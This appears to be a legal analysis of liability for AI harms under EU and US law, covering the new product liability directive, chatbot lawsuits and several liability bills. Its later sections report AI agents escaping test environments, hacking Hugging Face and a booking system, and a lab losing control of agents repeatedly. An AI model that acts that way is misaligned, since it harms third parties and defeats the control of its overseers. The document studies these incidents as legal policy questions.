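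The argument that American pressure led to the withdrawal rests on timing, which cannot settle the question. The Commission announced the withdrawal after a summit in Paris at which Vice President JD Vance criticised European AI regulation and met Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president. Frattone, writing on Verfassungsblog, says only that US opposition may have influenced the decision. Tiemo Wölken, a German Socialist MEP, sued the Commission for documents about the withdrawal after it delayed his requests. Those documents might settle the question.

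### Software as a product

The companion proposal became law as the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), or Directive 2024/2853. It replaces rules from 1985 but keeps strict liability for defective products. Software now counts as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Information does not count as a product. The directive's examples of information are media files, e-books and source code, so it is unclear how courts will treat a chatbot's false answer.

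A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public has a right to expect or that the law requires. This resembles the American consumer expectations test, and the claimant need not propose a better design. Courts must consider foreseeable misuse, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration, and a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Both rules would have helped the plaintiffs in the Benavides case, as would the rule that another person's fault does not reduce what the maker owes the victim. A court that found Autopilot defective under this law would have ordered Tesla to pay all the compensation instead of 33%. Tesla could then have sought a contribution from McGee if national law allowed it. Only fault by the victims, or by someone they were responsible for, could have reduced the sum.

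The 1985 rules let a maker escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. That defence is less suited to software, which the maker keeps changing after the sale. Under the new law, a product remains within the maker's control for as long as the maker can supply updates. The maker is liable for defects that come from an update, from continued learning, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. This directive does not require the maker to issue updates, but the maker may have to pay for harm caused by failing to issue them. An injured owner who carelessly failed to install an available update can lose some or all of the compensation.

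The preamble also addresses the responsibility gap by stating that a maker that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes. The designers of Calo's hybrid car could not escape liability just by saying that nobody foresaw what it would learn. They could still try to prove that the most advanced science available could not have revealed the defect. But the preamble applies that test to the whole period in which the maker controls the product, so not knowing about a flaw at launch is a poor defence if it becomes discoverable during that period. Makers can also avoid liability by proving that they never put the product on the market or into service, or that legal requirements caused the defect. They cannot limit their liability to victims by contract.

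The law does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. This partly addresses Asaro's concern about hobbyists. If a carmaker builds such software into a car, the carmaker, not the volunteers who wrote it, is liable for the software's defects. A company that gives software away as part of its business may still be liable.

### Proof under the new product law

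The disclosure rules resemble those in the withdrawn proposal, but they apply to every kind of product and only after a claim has reached court. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the defendant must disclose relevant evidence, subject to similar limits that keep disclosure proportionate and protect trade secrets. The defendant may have to compile new documents, and the court can require it to present technical material in an understandable form.

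The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but a court must presume a defect in any of these situations:

- the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, for example because it lacks a required data log;
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary or foreseeable use.

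If the claimant establishes a defect and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage.

A broader presumption covers cases where proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure. The claimant then has to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. One example in the preamble is a claim that would require explaining how an AI system works internally. Suppose a national court normally requires 90% certainty, and the evidence puts the chance that a known defect caused a crash at 60%. The claimant would lose under the ordinary standard but could win with the presumption, unless the maker disproved the link. These percentages are illustrative, since the directive attaches no number to "likely". The maker can rebut all of these presumptions.

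### When the new law applies

The new rules cover products that go on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. Older products, including most cars now on European roads, will stay under the 1985 rules. A major software update might bring an older car under the new law, because the directive treats a substantially modified product as new.

Member states must pass their national laws by 9 December 2026. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey by the law firm Reed Smith, lists Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as the only three that had finished by late summer. Twelve others had drafts, seven had taken early steps, and five had made no publicly known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, according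 to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). An injured person generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until national law contains it, so victims in countries that miss the deadline may have to rely on the old rules for a while.

National laws will also differ, although the directive generally forbids stricter or looser rules. Finland will not let manufacturers use the limits of scientific knowledge as a defence, while Germany mostly will. Finland and Sweden have drafted a lower threshold than "excessive difficulties" for the broader presumption, a difference that Reed Smith expects may end up in court.

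### A pedestrian and a job applicant

The new law lets people claim compensation for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, for damage to property not used exclusively for work, and for the loss of private data. Discrimination, invasion of privacy and purely financial loss are not enough on their own for a claim. Companies cannot claim for their own losses.

| | Pedestrian hit by a driverless car | Applicant wrongly rejected by a hiring system |
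|---|---|---|
| Main loss | Injury, medical costs and lost income | Lost salary, and perhaps discrimination |
| New product law | Covers the claim if the car or its software was defective | Does not cover the claim |
| Withdrawn AI Liability Directive | Might have helped with a fault claim, for example against a careless operator | Could have given access to evidence and a presumption that fault affected the score |
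| Other routes | National fault and traffic rules, including motor insurance | National fault rules and discrimination law |

If a driverless car sold in Germany in 2027 were in a crash like the one in Tempe, the victim's family could ask the court for the car's records of the last six seconds. If the maker failed to produce them, the court would presume a defect. If the records were too complex for the family to prove a defect, they could argue that a car that detects a person for more than five seconds without braking is probably defective. The collision alone would not be enough to establish this. If the cause was an operator's poor maintenance rather than a defect, the family would have to rely on national fault or traffic rules.

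The rejected applicant cannot use the new law to recover lost salary, even with clear proof that the software was faulty. If the system disadvantaged her because of her sex, ethnicity or age, EU equality law already shifts the burden of proof to the employer once she shows facts that suggest discrimination. But if she was rejected because the software misread her employment dates, she has to prove fault under national law.

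The withdrawn directive would have helped her more than the pedestrian, though perhaps less than its supporters hoped. Its preamble excluded damage caused by a human assessment when the AI system had only given information or advice, so an employer could have argued that a recruiter made the final decision after seeing the score. Frattone thinks courts could have closed this loophole by following an earlier EU ruling on credit scores and not applying the exclusion when the score had largely shaped the human decision.

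### The dispute in October 2026

The European Parliament returned to the subject on 22 October 2026, after AI agents had escaped from tests and OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called for the return of the AI Liability Directive. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative," and wanted a liability act that would also cover testing and development, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested a similar idea for models that can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

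Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right MEP, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. Virkkunen had taken a similar line on autonomous agents at a Dublin summit that month (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*). But parts of the Act are not yet in force, and its fines do not compensate victims, as Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate it, points out. The centre-right is not entirely united. Axel Voss, the German conservative who led the Parliament's work on the withdrawn directive, proposed an international inspection system that would include liability requirements.

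Van Sparrentak's proposal addresses a gap in the new product law. If an unreleased model escapes from a test and damages someone's files, its developer can argue that it never put the model on the market or into service. If the victim is a company, the law does not cover its losses.

Bringing back the 2022 text unchanged would only partly fill that gap. Companies could bring claims, but they would still have to prove fault. Unless the model counted as high-risk, they could not use the directive's disclosure rules, and a court would presume causation only if it found the link excessively difficult to prove. MEPs cannot introduce a liability act themselves, because only the Commission can propose EU legislation in this field.

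## Chatbots and AI agents: negligence, strict liability or a legal shield

The EU's new law treats software as a product, but no US federal statute does. Whether software counts as a product was not an obstacle in the Benavides case, because Autopilot came built into a car. A chatbot reaches its users over the internet and causes harm through words, so its maker can argue that it supplies a service or publishes speech and is therefore not subject to product liability.

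In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two mushroom hunters relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, ate a poisonous kind and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the publisher was not strictly liable, because product liability law covers the physical book and not the ideas in it. The court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, because pilots use charts much like a compass. It suggested that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also count as a product.

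### The chatbot suits

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on the chatbot app Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, its founders and Google. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* to go ahead. She held that the app was a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of an age check, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. The defendants also invoked the right to free speech, but Conway was not prepared to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that early stage.

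Her distinction between design and ideas will be hard to apply. Suppose a developer tunes a chatbot to agree with its users because agreeable chatbots keep people talking. The tuning is a design choice, but it can hurt someone only through what the chatbot writes. An appeals court might have dealt with this problem, but the defendants agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families. Kahn (2026) noted in October, in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, that Character.AI had since filed for bankruptcy. People with unpaid claims will probably have to compete with its other creditors.

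The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who killed himself in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August for design defect, failure to warn and negligence. OpenAI answered that he had misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Causation is another obstacle for families, because courts have traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that breaks the link between an earlier wrong and the death, though they make exceptions. The families' best reply is that a company has plainly foreseen the danger if it trains its chatbot to respond to suicidal users.

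OpenAI faces a dozen lawsuits alleging wrongful death, mental distress or public nuisance, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that at least eight states are also suing the company over harm to children and dangerous advice to adults. British Columbia's suit, over a mass school shooting, alleges that OpenAI failed to report the killer's violent activity on ChatGPT. That claim requires OpenAI to have a duty to protect people who may never have used its product.

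Congress could settle whether AI systems are products. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025, but Congress has not passed it. The act would classify AI systems as products, according to Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*. It would let people bring product liability claims under federal law against both developers and deployers. It would override state law only where the two conflict, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*.

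### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Existing tort law is poorly suited to the incident. Like Uber in Tempe, OpenAI was testing its technology rather than selling it, so product liability would probably not apply. Nobody was physically hurt, and American courts often refuse to compensate purely financial loss in negligence cases.

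A state can sue without having suffered such a loss. On 16 November California sued OpenAI in San Francisco under its unfair competition law and its law of public nuisance, which covers unreasonable interference with rights shared by the whole community. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its models could carry out cyberattacks and behave unpredictably, removed their safeguards for testing, and missed or ignored signs of escape in the preceding weeks. It also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

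If California can prove this, the case has no more of a responsibility gap than Calo's garage example, because OpenAI could foresee this kind of harm even if it could not predict the target.

California wants a judge to order changes in OpenAI's practices, impose civil penalties and make the company give up profits from the conduct. The total penalty depends heavily on how a court counts violations, because the unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 for each one. Counting 80 incidents would cost OpenAI at most $200,000, but counting a million misled customers could cost it $2.5 billion.

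The nuisance claim is less certain. In 2017 a California appeals court held former makers of lead paint liable for a public nuisance because they had promoted the paint for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous. Four years later, Oklahoma's supreme court refused to extend public nuisance law to the marketing of opioids. California's courts are more receptive to such claims, but the state will have to show that OpenAI's testing still threatens the public and that the company knew of the danger.

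OpenAI replies that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that the suit singles it out for a problem "identified by every major AI lab". That last point is a weak defence to a charge of carelessness. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case about tugboats without radios, a federal appeals court held that an entire industry can be careless. And if every major lab has identified the problem, OpenAI could foresee it too.

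A private group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), had sued first, filing in California on 29 September, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). The suit alleges a breach of the state's computer-access law. It seeks an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, but not damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". The law lets a computer's owner or lessee sue over a loss, so LASST may first have to show that it is entitled to sue.

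### Whether negligence is enough

Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they regard AI as socially useful. Victims would then have to prove carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Calo thinks negligence liability can still push companies towards better controls, as it has in computer security. In its July 2026 statement on English law, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior judges and lawyers, also says that existing rules apply, including negligence. An AI system has no legal personality, so liability falls on people and companies.

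Nobody has settled what reasonable care means for a company testing an agent that can hack. The company would also hold most of the evidence, as in other AI cases. Anat Lior of Drexel University replies that courts do not always need to look inside the system. If an autonomous vehicle runs a red light, a court can infer fault from that alone. Companies' own safety policies can also serve as a standard of care, and California alleges that OpenAI violated its own policies.

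Lior's reply works for agents only if careful companies can usually contain them. If agents sometimes escape even from the best-run laboratories, an escape is poor evidence of carelessness, and people harmed by a careful developer's agent get no compensation.

In negligence cases over AI agents, courts may also have to divide responsibility among more parties than a car crash usually involves. Axios describes an Australian who asked an AI agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else. The user had not asked it to hack anything, and the company that supplied the agent may have built it on another firm's model and run it on a third firm's computers. The person who lost the place could sue all of them, but the claim would be worth less than the filing fee. Small harms like this will rarely reach a court unless a state sues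 or many victims sue together.

### Treating advanced AI like blasting

The case for strict liability is based on the possibility that even careful companies will lose control of their agents. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Keith Porcaro of Duke Law School (2026) argues that AI poses a risk to digital infrastructure that no precaution can fully remove, just as blasting may throw debris somewhere unexpected. Porcaro therefore suggests treating AI as an abnormally dangerous activity. A court might then hold the company hosting a model and the person using it jointly liable, without deciding what good safety research looks like.

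Porcaro concedes that the doctrine has traditionally covered physical harm, not stolen data or lost money. Under the American Law Institute's summary of tort law, which many courts follow, a highly significant risk of physical harm must remain even when everyone takes reasonable care, and the activity must be outside common usage. Using a chatbot would fail both tests. Testing agents that can hack, with their safeguards removed, is much less common and might pass the second. Whether it passes the first depends on which systems the agents could reach, since an attack on a hospital could kill people.

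Porcaro's argument is also in tension with California's. If better containment would have stopped the break-in, ordinary negligence law can deal with it. Strict liability matters most for escapes that good containment would not have prevented. OpenAI's reply that every laboratory has the problem may help it against a charge of carelessness, but it also supports Porcaro's argument.

A legislature could avoid the doctrinal difficulty by declaring the activity abnormally dangerous. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute published a model state law that does this, Tsalidis's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act. It applies to a frontier model that causes any of the following:

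- at least 100 deaths;
- serious injury or illness to at least 500 people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
- more than $1 billion in property damage.

The act counts deaths and injuries from a single event or added up over twelve months across all of a developer's models. It covers only companies that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in a training run and that control a general-purpose model capable of such harm. It exempts deployers, cloud providers, ordinary users and universities, though other laws still apply to them. A victim can recover the whole loss from any covered developer that contributed to the model, and that developer can then seek a share from the others. Developers cannot use contracts to shift this liability to their customers. They also cannot use the responsibility gap as a defence by arguing that the model acted autonomously or unexpectedly.

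The thresholds keep small companies out, but they have odd effects. The family of the first person to die might not know whether the act applies until the hundredth death. The act would not cover a developer that reached the same capabilities with less computing power. It would almost certainly not cover the Hugging Face break-in either, because the known damage was far too small.

### A shield for companies that publish safety reports

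Illinois considered nearly the opposite rule for harms of about the same size. Under SB 3444, a frontier developer would not be liable for death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or for at least $1 billion in property damage, unless it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. To qualify for this shield, the developer would have to publish safety and transparency reports (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*). The shield would cover harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons made with the developer's AI.

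The rules differ most when a developer is careless but not reckless. The table assumes $2 billion in property damage, a covered developer that has published its reports, and victims who can prove their case.

| The developer | Ordinary negligence law | ARCH Act | SB 3444 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took reasonable care | Victims bear the loss | Developer pays | Victims bear the loss |
| Was careless | Developer pays | Developer pays | Victims bear the loss |
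| Was reckless | Developer pays | Developer pays | Developer pays |

Under SB 3444, a developer could also have owed less for a larger disaster than for a smaller one. For example, a careless developer could have owed $900 million for $900 million of property damage, but nothing for $1.1 billion of damage.

OpenAI backed the bill in April 2026, saying its approach reduces the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Gabriel Weil of Touro University said in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) that developers would get almost complete protection in return for a very weak requirement. The bill provided no way to enforce the safety plans companies published.

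A better argument for some kind of shield is that a developer earns only part of the value its models create, so making it pay for every harm could stop it from releasing models that do more good than damage. But the United States has usually asked for something in return. Vaccine makers gained limits on lawsuits when Congress set up a fund to compensate people injured by vaccines, while SB 3444 offered victims no fund.

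State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced the bill on 4 February, and it reached the Senate's AI and social media committee two weeks later, according to PPC Land (2026). Experts told Munis it was unlikely to pass, and there is no sign that it has become law. The idea has little support in Washington either. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reports that in September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected the idea that the government should shield AI companies from liability.

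### What strict liability could do to open models

Kahn's article in Fortune raises three objections to strict liability: it might not work, it could curtail open-source development, and it might push AI companies into their customers' businesses.

Under the ARCH Act, a covered developer that releases a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it, would be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any use or modified version over the next five years. Because the developer cannot withdraw the weights or monitor their use, and may earn nothing from most users, a cautious company would stop releasing open models.

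Supporters of the act can reply that this is the intention, since users can strip the safeguards from an open model, and that volunteers who adapt the model would owe nothing under the act. But those volunteers depend on large companies to release models. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) reports that more than 70 companies, including Google and Microsoft, have urged policymakers not to ban open models because such models help defenders and make AI more transparent. A state court would also find it hard to collect from a foreign developer with no American assets, so the rule could discourage American releases while foreign ones continued.

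The worry about customers' businesses follows from the same incentives. If a developer must pay for any harm a law firm or hospital causes with its model, it may prefer to sell legal or medical services itself, where it can control how the model is used. The ARCH Act would strengthen that incentive because it would stop developers from using contracts to make customers share the cost. Developers could still raise prices for risky uses or refuse to sell to careless customers, which might be a good result.

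### Harms too large for any company to pay

Strict liability might fail to deter companies because a bankrupt company cannot pay. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion plans a test with a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of harm. The expected harm is $5 billion. The company can lose only what it has, so its expected liability is $500 million, and it would refuse to spend $1 billion on a safeguard that removed the risk entirely. In general, if *p* is the chance of a disaster, *H* the harm and *W* the company's wealth, liability gives the company a reason to spend up to

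*p* × min(*H*, *W*)

on prevention, when the harm would justify spending up to *p* × *H*. Negligence has the same weakness.

Weil has proposed punitive damages in smaller cases that came close to disaster, so that companies pay for the large risk while they still can. In the example, $450 billion of the harm would go uncompensated. If ten such cases occurred for every disaster, courts would need to award $45 billion in punitive damages in each. The US Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards above nine times compensation will be constitutional, so a break-in that did $10 million of damage would probably support $90 million at most.

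Compulsory insurance would give an insurer a financial stake before any harm occurs, and the insurer could refuse to cover a badly run test. Insurers cannot yet do this well. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains that they cannot see which models their customers run or whether the promised safeguards exist. They therefore cannot price the risk that insured companies may take less care, or that the riskiest companies have the most reason to buy cover. The cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature. Insurance also cannot cover unlimited losses. Tsalidis (2026), in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, argues for strict liability because a failure could do more damage than any victim, deployer or insurer could absorb, but most developers could not absorb it either.

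American nuclear power offers one model for sharing such a loss. Each plant buys private insurance, and after a serious accident all reactor operators must contribute to a common pool, which brings total coverage to roughly $16 billion. The law limits the industry's liability to about that amount and leaves Congress to decide how to handle any further losses. The few companies that build frontier models could form a similar pool, which would also give each of them a reason to watch the others.

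A no-fault fund, like the one suggested for driverless cars, would go further. It would suit cases in which nobody was careless or the responsible company had gone out of business. Any levy on developers would have to rise with their record of incidents, because a flat levy would charge careful and careless developers the same and do nothing for safety. The fund would also need public money behind it, since saving $5 billion a year would take a century to cover a $500 billion disaster.

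### The bills in Congress

On 30 September 2026 a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on attacks by AI agents. Hawley, its chairman, summed up the rule he wanted as "if you break it, you pay for it". Paul Ohm of Georgetown University said that state tort law could already hold AI companies to account, but also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Most of the other Republicans on the panel stressed competition with China.

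Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reported on 1 October that Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy had introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act. The bill would amend the main federal law against hacking. According to 葉, operators would face civil and criminal liability if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. Developers would face the same liability if they failed to take reasonable precautions and knew, or should have known, that their agent could hack.

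This is much closer to negligence than to Hawley's slogan, since a developer that took reasonable precautions would owe nothing. The larger change is in criminal law. In Tech Policy Lab's *Legal gray area surrounds AI models launching cyberattacks, Co-Director says* (2026), Calo doubts that prosecutors could convict anyone over an incident like the one in July, because a company would have to be at least reckless. The bill would let prosecutors rely on what a developer should have known, which is an unusually low standard for a serious crime.

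*Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that on 7 October Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. That could help a company in Hugging Face's position, but Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes the text as draft legislation.

Altman has suggested liability for models that can hack on their own, an idea that came up in the European Parliament's October debate. This is a change from OpenAI's support for the Illinois shield. No known bill would put his suggestion into law.
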